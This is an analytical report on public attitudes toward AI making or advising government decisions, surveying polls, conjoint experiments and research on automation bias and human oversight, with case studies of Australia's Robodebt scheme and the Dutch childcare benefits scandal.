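It also suggests that many people want to make more of the decisions themselves, an option that the usual comparison between AI and politicians leaves out. Nearly half the participants said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything, and giving ministers a better adviser would do little about that.

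The project doesn't present its surveys as nationally representative polls. It recruits people online through the research platform Prolific, and two-thirds of the ninth round's participants were under 35. Participants were also more urban and more used to digital technology than the world's population. The results are therefore weak evidence about people such as elderly farmers in Bihar, and they can't be used to rank countries.

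### The poll in which 41 per cent of young voters chose AI

One American poll gave a very different result. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Respondents considered a proposal to take power away from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions. Forty-one per cent supported the proposal, including 21 per cent who supported it strongly, and 49 per cent opposed it.

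| | Rutgers | Rasmussen Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | University-led research project | Heartland Institute |
| Date | 5 July to 1 August 2026 | 31 October to 2 November 2025 |
| Sample | 5,154 US adults, from online panels with quotas | 1,496 likely US voters, by telephone and online |
| Age | 18 and over | 18 to 39 |
| Decisions | Hiring, loans, college admission, parole, medical priority | Most public policy |
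| Choices | Included AI that assists without making the final call | Support or oppose a transfer of power |
| Would let AI decide | Under 10% | 41% |

Youth alone can't explain the 41 per cent figure. People under 40 are more than a third of US adults, so if 41 per cent of them wanted AI to control most policy, that would be at least 13 per cent of all adults, even if nobody older agreed. But only 4 per cent of adults told Pew a few months earlier that AI should play a big role in governing. The Global Dialogues' participants were also mostly young, and hardly any of them chose to have AI decide for them.

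The answer choices probably matter more. A voter fed up with Congress who hears one proposal for replacing it can either support the proposal or seem to defend Congress. The Rutgers respondents, by contrast, could accept AI's help and keep a person in charge. An "advanced" system in control of policy in general is also easier to imagine than one that refuses your own loan.

The Global Dialogues show the same effect of format within one project. In *Democracy and AI*, 28 per cent agreed that an AI system should overrule the authorities or set existing rules aside when it works out that this would give a better result, far more than the 3.7 per cent who picked AI from a list of ways to make community decisions. When a survey asks people to approve a statement, some tend to agree with almost anything. This may have happened in the Rasmussen poll, where 36 per cent would also have let AI determine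 people's rights and 35 per cent would have given it control of all the world's largest militaries. These could be sincere views, but support was only six points lower for military control than for domestic policy, which seems a little too small a difference.

Pickering and colleagues' British results don't fit this explanation perfectly, because respondents rejected replacing politicians with AI without being offered a list. But they had just rated the use of AI to help MPs, so they had already had a chance to support something milder.

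Heartland has a fairly plain interest in an alarming result. Donald Kendal, who directs its Emerging Issues Center, called the findings "stunning" and warned of a dangerous trajectory for a society that values liberty. That interest isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the poll, and the blunt phrase about taking power away from lawmakers should, if anything, have made people less likely to agree. The 41 per cent is best read as the share of young likely voters who would say yes to this proposal when offered no alternative, and it may include a fair number who weren't thinking hard about it.

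High numbers like these predate chatbots. In January 2019, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries, including Britain, Germany and France, and a quarter preferred AI to politicians for decisions about governing their country. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* describes the question both as AI making policy decisions and as AI guiding them, so it is hard to know which the quarter wanted. Hardly any of them can have had a particular system in mind, and IE's Diego Rubio attributed the answer to mistrust of governments and politicians.

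### Who leans which way

**Age.** Younger people in both Britain and Japan were more willing to let AI decide instead of politicians. In Britain, 20-year-olds scored about half a point higher than 70-year-olds on the five-point scale. But in the Annenberg survey, 36 per cent of Americans under 30 expected AI to make government services less effective, compared with 22 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Perhaps younger people are less attached to existing institutions, or perhaps young Americans differ from young Britons. Nobody in these surveys was asked both questions. In Sweden, age made no significant difference to which of the three groups people belonged to.

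**Sex.** Women were less favourable than men to AI in politics in both countries that Pickering and colleagues studied. In the Rasmussen poll, 37 per cent of young women supported handing policy over to AI, compared with 46 per cent of young men. In Britain, most of the gap disappeared after the researchers took account of how frightening, beneficial and usable people found AI, so the gap seems to have little to do with parliament itself. In Sweden, however, men's odds of being in the group that expected both benefits and serious harm, rather than mainly benefits, were about one and a half times women's.

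**Education.** British graduates were more favourable than non-graduates to AI that helps MPs. Among people with similar attitudes to AI, graduates in both countries were slightly less favourable to AI that replaces politicians. In Sweden, the odds of being an optimist rather than a sceptic were about two and a half times as high for people with higher education as for others. Education may make people expect more from AI but also care more about who decides, though its effects on support for delegating decisions to AI are small.

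Of the Americans who used AI most, 36 per cent expected it to improve government services and 24 per cent expected it to make them worse. Among people who hadn't used it in the past month, the figures were 12 and 40 per cent. Using AI may make people more hopeful, or people who are already hopeful may use it more. Even so, 48 per cent of daily users in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI.

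**Politics.** Republicans were more hopeful than Democrats about AI in government services in early 2026, though American partisans have recently swapped positions on confidence in AI. In Britain, people further to the right were more favourable to AI helping MPs and to AI replacing them. In Japan, ideology made no significant difference to views on either.

Japanese respondents were more favourable than British respondents on both parliamentary questions, and the gap was more than twice as large for AI that decides as for AI that helps. Pickering and colleagues point to Japan's long acceptance of robots as an explanation. Some of the gap may come from how people use the response scale, because Japanese respondents often avoid the extremes in surveys on any subject.

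**Trust.** In Japan and Britain, the two countries where researchers measured it, the people most open to AI in parliament tended to be those who already trusted the government to use it or who liked AI. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more favourable to letting AI decide. In Britain, trust made no significant difference to that question, but people with more trust were more favourable to AI that helps MPs. These results don't fit the view, held by both Kendal and Rubio, that people turn to AI because they have lost faith in politicians. If that were right, people who distrust the government should be the keenest to replace politicians. Disillusion may still explain some of the answers when a pollster compares AI directly with politicians. One-off surveys can't show whether trust causes acceptance, but experiments that change one detail of an arrangement at a time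 could test it.

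## What makes people accept more or less authority for AI?

People object most to AI that decides alone. In experiments, they object much less when AI makes recommendations and a politician or official decides. Once a human has some part in the process, people seem to care more about accuracy, cost and the right to appeal than about how much of the decision the human makes. Their views also depend on who runs the system, what they have just heard about it and whether they are comparing it with human decision-makers.

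### How the experiments work

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly show respondents different descriptions and compare their answers. To find out whether people mind software deciding a disability claim, researchers could tell half a sample that a caseworker decides and the other half that a computer does, then ask everyone how fair the process is. Because the versions are assigned at random, the two halves should be alike on average in age, politics and attitudes toward computers. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the description caused the difference.

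A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Respondents see two systems side by side in a table, choose one, and then do the same with new pairs. A computer picks each feature at random, so an accurate system is as likely to be expensive as cheap. To measure the effect of accuracy, researchers subtract how often people chose the inaccurate systems from how often they chose the accurate ones, averaging over the other features. If people chose accurate systems 58 per cent of the time and inaccurate ones 42 per cent, the effect is 16 percentage points. The result depends on which levels of accuracy the researchers compare, because a rise from 80 to 99 per cent will change more people's choices than a rise from 97 to 99.

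Researchers often report effects on rating-scale answers in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### AI that proposes and AI that decides

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested three ways of deciding how to divide the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019 they showed 572 members of a German-language online panel the same pie chart with one of three short texts. One group read that EU politicians decided the budget, as they do now, another that an AI system decided it alone, and the third that an AI system proposed a budget, which politicians then passed.

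Respondents rated AI alone below politicians on every measure. The gap was widest, at about half a standard deviation, for input legitimacy (here meaning whether people like them could influence the decision). It was closer to a third for throughput legitimacy (whether the process was fair and appropriate) and for acceptance of the budget. Respondents also thought AI alone was slightly less likely to achieve goals such as better transport links. Starke and Lünich had expected the opposite. The budget never changed, so the lower ratings can only have come from the description of who decided it.

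Most of this penalty disappeared when politicians had to pass the AI's proposal. Starke and Lünich detected a difference from politicians alone only in input legitimacy, which was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The score for politicians alone was already low, at 1.9 out of 5. With fewer than 200 people in each of these two groups, the study could have missed small differences in the other ratings.

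A larger follow-up had similar results. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 German citizens in summer 2022 about choosing sites for onshore wind turbines. In one version an AI system proposed the sites, and in the other a citizens' council did. A regional authority had to approve them in both. People thought the council gave citizens slightly more of a say, but their ratings of the process and its results did not detectably differ. It is surprising that a council made up of citizens didn't have a larger advantage, though the AI may have been helped by being described as taking account of data on local acceptance. As Lünich and colleagues point out, they compared two whole arrangements, so they can't isolate the effect of the AI.

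*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies of people in Britain. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, human experts or citizens, and they preferred it to advise those people rather than decide by itself. They didn't want to exclude it altogether. They thought that AI, like human experts, contributed more to good results than to giving people a say or making the process fair. They also thought it was better suited to decisions with little ideological content.

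### Accuracy, cost and appeals

On this evidence, a government might win people over by giving officials a larger share of each decision. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) tested that idea in a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in Britain in December 2019. Respondents chose one system from each of five pairs for deciding work visas, then did the same for residents' parking permits. Some read that parking permits depended on location, which left the council little discretion, while others read that they depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left it a lot.

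The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often people chose a system.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Appeals become impossible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Details of the algorithm become unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |
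| Official's share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

In the bottom row, only the figure for visas is clearly distinguishable from zero. For visas, raising accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent added 8 points, twice as many as giving an official three-quarters of the decision instead of none.

Horvath and colleagues had also expected human involvement to make up for a system's faults, but found little sign that it did. People were hardly any more forgiving of errors, secrecy or a missing right of appeal when an official had a larger share of the decision. The main exception was that they minded expensive parking permits somewhat less. There was weak evidence that, when the council had a lot of discretion, respondents saw no benefit in giving officials more than a quarter of the decision. They may have worried about favouritism if a council officer could judge whose caring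 duties deserved a parking space.

The effect of an official's involvement was small on average, but larger among people who would rather deal with an official in person or by phone. They chose visa systems 47 per cent of the time when the algorithm made the whole decision, and 54 per cent when an official made most of it. The official's share of the decision made little difference to people who preferred to use an app.

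An appeal presumably brings in a person too, so respondents may have cared about human involvement more than the bottom row suggests. They seem to have wanted someone to turn to when a decision goes wrong more than they wanted an official to take part in every decision.

### Who uses the system

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, kept the technology fairly constant and varied the institution. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they asked 4,198 Americans to imagine either the local sheriff's office or the FBI adopting an AI tool. The tool either predicted where crime would happen or reviewed cases for officer misconduct. Half the descriptions added that the agency lacked the money and expertise to use the tool fully.

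Respondents trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use AI responsibly, by 0.24 standard deviations. They were also more willing to pay taxes and share their own data for the sheriff's tool. But support for adopting the tool was similar, at 2.84 out of 5 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI. Republicans accounted for much of the difference in trust, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff very slightly less than the FBI. Every description involved AI, so the experiment can't show whether people were judging the sheriff's use of AI or just the sheriff.

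Overall, people were about as favourable to AI used to monitor the police as to AI that helps the police monitor the public, although Republicans leaned towards monitoring the public and Democrats towards monitoring the police. Whether the agency was equipped to use the tool also made almost no difference. That is worrying, because an agency without the necessary staff is unlikely to notice the tool's mistakes.

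AI can also change how people see the official who uses it. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), from the Norwegian research project fAIrgov, summarises an experiment with 4,569 people. In it, König and Arnesen described a teacher who used AI to help assess pupils and an official who used it to divide money among schools. Using AI made these public servants seem less warm and less competent, which made their decisions less acceptable. The effect was stronger for public servants who deal directly with citizens, such as the teacher.

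This qualifies the encouraging results for AI that only advises. Claimants may think less of caseworkers who use AI, even when the caseworkers stay in charge. In related experiments, fAIrgov's researchers found that when officials use AI, people tend to care less about their technical expertise and sometimes want officials who are more like themselves. If software can look up the rules, a claimant with a bad back, for example, may prefer a caseworker who has lived with one.

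### What people learn about AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) examines how people react to hearing about AI's benefits and risks. About 1,200 people in Britain each read three short accounts of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and the risk of releasing defendants on bail. In some accounts, officials did the work. In others, AI did the routine parts, with clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits and added one of three risks: the state might become dependent on AI and lose its own expertise, people might be unable to contest decisions fully, or it might be impossible to see how the system reached them.

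On a seven-point scale, trust in government averaged 3.2 when officials did the work and 3.7 when AI did it well. But using AI well also increased people's sense that they were losing control over important decisions, by 0.36 points.

Adding any of the three risks had a much larger effect. Compared with when officials did the work, the sense of lost control rose from 4.1 to about 5.4, an increase of almost 0.9 standard deviations, and trust fell. Between 66 and 71 per cent of respondents wanted the state to use less AI. The pattern held for taxes, benefits and bail.

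None of the accounts gave an equivalent warning about officials. A paragraph explaining that caseworkers' reasons can be hard to follow, or that appeals can take months, might have lowered trust in them too. The experiment is good evidence that bad news about AI alarms people, but it can't show that the same news about a human office would alarm them less.

Wuttke and colleagues fear "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency win support for AI, governments use it more widely, people learn about the risks, and support collapses. A Norwegian experiment gives some reason to doubt the last step.

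*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll, in which citizens study an issue, discuss it in groups and question experts, answering the same survey before and after. The researchers invited people at random from Norway's population register, and 207 took part in 2022. Of these, 118 discussed whether to use AI in settling refugees, deciding whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and granting parole. The other 89 were a control group that discussed carbon capture. Everyone received briefing material before the five-hour online event (Arnesen, *Enhancing public sector AI*).

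Discussion made people more favourable to AI in all three cases. Support rose 0.85 to 1 point more than in the control group on a seven-point scale, or roughly 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, according to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). Support for using AI in parole decisions rose from 3.6 (slight opposition) to 4.5 (slight support).

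The people who gave up five hours to discuss AI weren't typical of those invited. Sixty-one per cent of them had a higher education, compared with 36 per cent of those who didn't take part. The participants became keener on AI, but they didn't necessarily want to give it more authority, because the survey asked whether the authorities should be open to using AI "when deciding", which could mean anything from an advisory system to full control.

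Learning about AI therefore lowered support in Britain and raised it in Norway, most likely because the participants learned different things. The British respondents read a paragraph about one risk and answered straight away, while the Norwegians read about specific tasks and could ask an expert about their concerns. Norwegians may also trust their government more. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* reports interviews with 20 people in Norway who had seen a prototype of an AI welfare service, and attributes their generally positive attitude partly to high trust in government and partly to the reassurance of having humans in the loop.

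### Comparing AI with people

People's opinions of AI also depend on what they compare it with. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants estimated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI chose the candidates, and if human recruiters did. Only the order of the two questions differed between participants.

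People were more worried about discrimination by human recruiters if they had just thought about AI, and less worried about discrimination by AI if they had just thought about human recruiters. Florian Stoeckel, who led the work, suggests that such comparisons could make some people more open to AI in public decisions. That is possible, but the questions were about the risk of discrimination, not about whether a human or AI should make the decision. The university's announcement also doesn't include the size of the shifts.

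The result still matters for interpreting other surveys. A pollster who asks about biased officials just before asking about AI will probably get more favorable answers about AI than one who asks about AI first.

### Why human involvement matters in some studies and hardly at all in others

These experiments appear to conflict. Respondents in the studies by Starke and Lünich and by Haesevoets and colleagues clearly wanted people to make the decisions, but those in the study by Horvath and colleagues barely cared whether an official made most of a decision or none of it.

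Higher stakes don't seem to explain the difference. Lünich and colleagues tested this by showing half their respondents a quotation in which Germany's economics minister described energy as a weapon, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The quotation made no detectable difference to how people compared the AI with the citizens' council. This wasn't a strong test, because respondents who hadn't seen the quotation already thought national security played some part in the decision. But the other studies had similar results. A work visa matters far more to an applicant than a parking space, yet the official's share was worth only 4 points for visas and 3 for parking permits based on location. Wuttke and colleagues' results for tax also resembled those for bail.

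Stakes may still affect how much people like the idea of AI in general. The Norwegians were less favourable to using it for parole than for refugees or sick leave, both before and after their discussion.

**Political content** is a more promising explanation. Haesevoets and colleagues found that people thought AI less suitable for ideological decisions, and the EU budget determines which causes get money, while a parking office applies rules that others have already debated. But people in Germany barely minded AI proposing sites for wind turbines, which are also contentious there. Politics may matter mainly when AI has the final say. Researchers could test this by giving AI the final say over both a budget and a parking permit.

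How the researchers designed their questions probably explains most of the conflict. Every system that Horvath and colleagues offered included a person. Even at the lowest level of human involvement, an administrator processed the application, "with 100% of the decision made by the computer algorithm". Respondents who chose that system could still imagine an official handling the application, so their answers are more comparable with views on politicians passing an AI's budget than with views on AI setting the budget alone.

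The next table puts the results on roughly the same scale. A change of 4 percentage points in a choice between two options is about 0.08 standard deviations.

| Study | Arrangement with more human involvement | Arrangement with less | Effect of the change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and Lünich | Politicians decide | AI decides alone | −0.2 to −0.5 |
| Starke and Lünich | Politicians decide | AI proposes, politicians pass | About −0.25 for having a say; otherwise none detected |
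| Lünich and colleagues | Citizens' council proposes, authority approves | AI proposes, authority approves | Slightly negative for having a say; otherwise none detected |
| Horvath and colleagues | Official makes 75% of the decision | Official processes the case, algorithm makes the whole decision | −0.08 at most |

The studies measured different outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but their results no longer look contradictory. People object much more to removing the human decision-maker than to changing how much that person does. Baum and Laux put the important dividing line at the point where a decision no longer needs a person's consent. The budget study can't show whether support drops there, because it had no version in which politicians could only veto the AI's budget.

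The studies also gave respondents different information. Horvath and colleagues told people how accurate each system was and whether they could appeal. Starke and Lünich's respondents had to guess, and someone who reads that AI decides alone may reasonably imagine that nobody will catch its mistakes or respond to complaints. Some of the apparent demand for a human decider may therefore be a demand for accurate decisions and a way to challenge them. That can't explain all of it, because most participants in the Global Dialogues ruled out AI making everyone's rules even if it decided more accurately than people.

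Finally, people answering a direct question can favour human deciders without giving anything up, while in a conjoint experiment they may have to give up accuracy or money. A person can sincerely believe that officials should decide visas and still choose a system that makes one mistake in a hundred over one that makes twenty. The large gap in accuracy made that choice easy, though. If the two systems had been 97 and 99 per cent accurate, the official's share in the decision might have mattered more by comparison.

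### How far the results apply

Almost everyone in these experiments was judging an imaginary system from a short description. Real applicants rarely get a table of accuracy rates and costs, and probably few of the British respondents were waiting for a British work visa. Someone whose application has just failed may care much more than they did about whether a person looked at it.

The experiments also come from Europe and the United States, which is typical of the field according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Twenty-eight per cent of the studies covered the United States, while under 6 per cent covered India, which has more than four times as many people. Only about one in eight was a survey experiment. The results could be quite different in a country where officials routinely ask for bribes, because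 the promise that a human will make the decision may reassure nobody.

Much of the evidence also predates the release of ChatGPT, when most respondents had never had a conversation with a capable AI system. The budget and permit experiments date from 2019, the policing experiment from 2021 and early 2022, and the wind turbine study and the Norwegian discussions from the summer and early autumn of 2022. Wuttke and colleagues' newer results suggest that people still both welcome AI's benefits and fear a loss of control.

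The importance of accuracy may have changed more. In 2019 people chose between systems that got 80, 90 or 99 per cent of decisions right. If they come to expect 99 per cent from any system a government buys, accuracy will no longer help them choose, and they may care more about whether they can appeal and who would hear the appeal.

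## Does keeping a human in charge work as people expect?

People who want a person to make the final decision mostly expect that person to catch the machine's mistakes. This requires officials to tell good advice from bad, because following every recommendation doesn't improve decisions and overruling recommendations at random makes them worse. Most of the evidence suggests that people are rather poor at telling good advice from bad, and only partly because they follow the machine's advice blindly.

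### Automation bias and the supervisor out of practice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A caseworker might refuse a claim because the software recommends refusal, even though a surgeon's letter in the file supports the claim. It also includes failing to act, as when an official overlooks a suspicious invoice because no alert appeared. Psychologists have documented the bias mainly in aviation and healthcare, among both experts and novices. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research which found that training can reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

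*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on industrial plants and flight decks, explained why supervising a machine is hard. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become an inexperienced one. Operators are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal running.

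Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the operator must judge whether the computer has decided correctly, even though managers installed it because it decides better than the operator does. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training, though a finance ministry is unlikely to agree.

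Unlike a chemical plant operator, a caseworker in a benefits office can usually put a puzzling case aside until the next day. But the loss of skill may be worse in a benefits office. Bainbridge noted that the plant supervisors of the time had once run their plants by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Caseworkers hired after the software arrives may also lack the skills of those who did the work without it.

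### Three Dutch experiments

Most research on automation bias came from outside government, so *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested it on a public decision. Participants imagined sitting on a Dutch school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, others that consultants had, and everyone read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to believe the score or the evaluation.

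The table shows how many of them dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the three experiments found automation bias. The differences among citizens were small enough to be due to chance, and the civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants.

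In the second experiment, some participants saw a Moroccan-sounding name for the teacher with the lowest score. They dismissed that teacher 12.3 per cent of the time, against 8.6 per cent when the name was typically Dutch, whether the score came from an algorithm or from people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The statistical evidence for it is borderline. The civil servants showed the opposite pattern, dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 5.0 per cent of the time and the Dutch one 8.3 per cent. This is probably because the childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the Dutch government a few weeks earlier, had made officials wary of both algorithms and discrimination.

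Reassuringly, people don't defer to a number just because a computer produced it. But the participants made one decision, with the contradictory evidence printed beside the score, whereas an official with a full queue has to look for such evidence. The task also had no right answer. If the scores really were 95 per cent accurate, many of the people who ignored them may have dismissed the wrong teacher.

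### Overseeing an AI that discriminates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct discriminatory AI advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid money.

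Some professionals decided alone. A second group got advice from a "generic" AI, which considered gender and nationality and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A third group got advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

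The warning seems to have had little effect, because participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. On their own, they had favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, these people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Advice that people reject nearly half the time can therefore still change who gets the job. This weakens the case for treating frequent disagreement with a system as a sign of genuine review, as some European and British guidance does.

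The participants weren't officials, and they earned more if their chosen applicant performed well. Following the AI usually earned them more, and the generic version was the more accurate of the two on the data used to build it. But officials also have targets to meet. In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The Commission's own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

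### Police, judges and child protection staff

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but they tend to do it to detain people whom the tool would release. Several studies found that they were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its advice don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong advice more. Those experiments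 predate today's language models, which can write a fluent justification for almost any decision, so the problem may well be worse now.

The evidence is less one-sided for child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of neglect and abuse, staff overrode many of its errors. The county trains its staff and requires anyone who overrides the tool to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists these rules as worth testing, since nobody has established whether they explain the result.

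Green's second complaint is that a promise of oversight makes a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the risk score that Dressel and Farid tested, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that such a tool is useful only if it can change some sentences, which means it has to be good enough to do so.

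Some of Green's evidence depends on a view of what judges should do. A judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may care more about public safety, though that can't excuse treating Black and white defendants differently when they have the same score. Weak oversight also doesn't mean an agency should let the system decide alone, and Green doesn't recommend that.

### How many errors get past a reviewer?

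The numbers in this example are invented. An AI system drafts decisions on benefit claims and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Every draft needs approval from a reviewer, who has 400 minutes a day. The reviewer catches a share of the errors equal to *t* / (*t* + 10), where *t* is the minutes spent on each case, so ten minutes per case catches half. The number of errors that pass is the number of cases, times 0.05, times the share of errors the reviewer misses.

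| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Errors in the drafts | Share caught | Errors that pass each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 67% | 0.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80 | 5 | 4 | 33% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 2 | 10 | 17% | 8.3 |

A reviewer who goes from 40 cases a day to 200 handles five times as many cases but misses about eight times as many errors. The reviewer also catches more errors, 1.7 a day instead of 1, so a manager who counts corrections would think review had improved.

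Reviewers also make some correct decisions wrong. Suppose that, at ten minutes a case, they wrongly change 2 per cent of the correct drafts. In 1,000 claims they would fix 25 of the 50 errors and add 19 new ones, leaving 44 wrong decisions instead of 50. If a better system made only 10 errors in 1,000, the same reviewers would fix 5 and add about 20, raising the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 25. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the system gets more than about 3.8 per cent of its decisions wrong.

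The real experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled show much the same pattern. Bainbridge's point about attention suggests the catch rate would also fall as errors became rarer. An agency can't know whether its reviewers help unless it has measured these rates.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed most of the human checking to save money. The system made decisions about people's debts, but it followed fixed rules, so it wasn't AI in the modern sense. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) contains extracts from the official inquiry's report that describe how the scheme worked.

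Australian law based welfare payments on what a person earned in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared what people had declared with employers' figures from the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If the two didn't match, it told the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't, or only confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights and raised a debt wherever the average was above the limit.

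A hypothetical student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for six months with no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the pay is A$500 a fortnight, so the student seems to have had undeclared earnings throughout the claim.

Officials could have checked this easily, as they had before Robodebt, when compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt the department sent 20,000 notices a week. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and the department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online system, had debts based on averages. The notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debts.

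More staff might not have fixed the scheme. A manual version in 2015 used the same tax data to raise debts against people who didn't respond. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging. A careful officer could have cancelled the student's debt but couldn't have changed the rule that produced it.

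Sources differ on how many people Robodebt affected. ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, while The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives a figure of more than 440,000. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the government recovered A$1.76 billion and that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three known suicides. A settlement announced in September 2025 brought total refunds and compensation to about A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

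### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority kept people in the process. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount that it used a learning algorithm to pick out high-risk applications for childcare benefits, with nationality as one of the features. The algorithm didn't refuse applications itself. Tax employees checked the ones it flagged by hand and could ask the families for more information.

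Officials could have cleared the families who were entitled to the money by checking each case fairly. Instead, they wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. The affair affected tens of thousands of families, largely of Moroccan, Turkish and Dutch Antillean origin, and some suffered bankruptcy, mental illness or family breakdown. A parliamentary report called it an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

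Even an unprejudiced employee would have had trouble seeing the algorithm's bias. An employee can tell from a single file that a family has done nothing wrong, but finding out that the system flags Moroccan-Dutch families more often than others with similar finances is a job for an auditor, who can compare many files.

### Someone to answer for the decision

There are reasons besides accuracy to want a human to make the decision. A named official can hear a claimant out, give reasons and answer for the result, and those are benefits even if the official makes as many mistakes as the software. Many people seem to value them, and Horvath and colleagues found that people also care about the right to appeal.

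Naming an official on the letter does little good, though, if that official has no power. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that human oversight can weaken accountability in this way, because the blame falls on junior staff rather than on those who bought and designed the system. Claimants therefore also need to know who chose the software.

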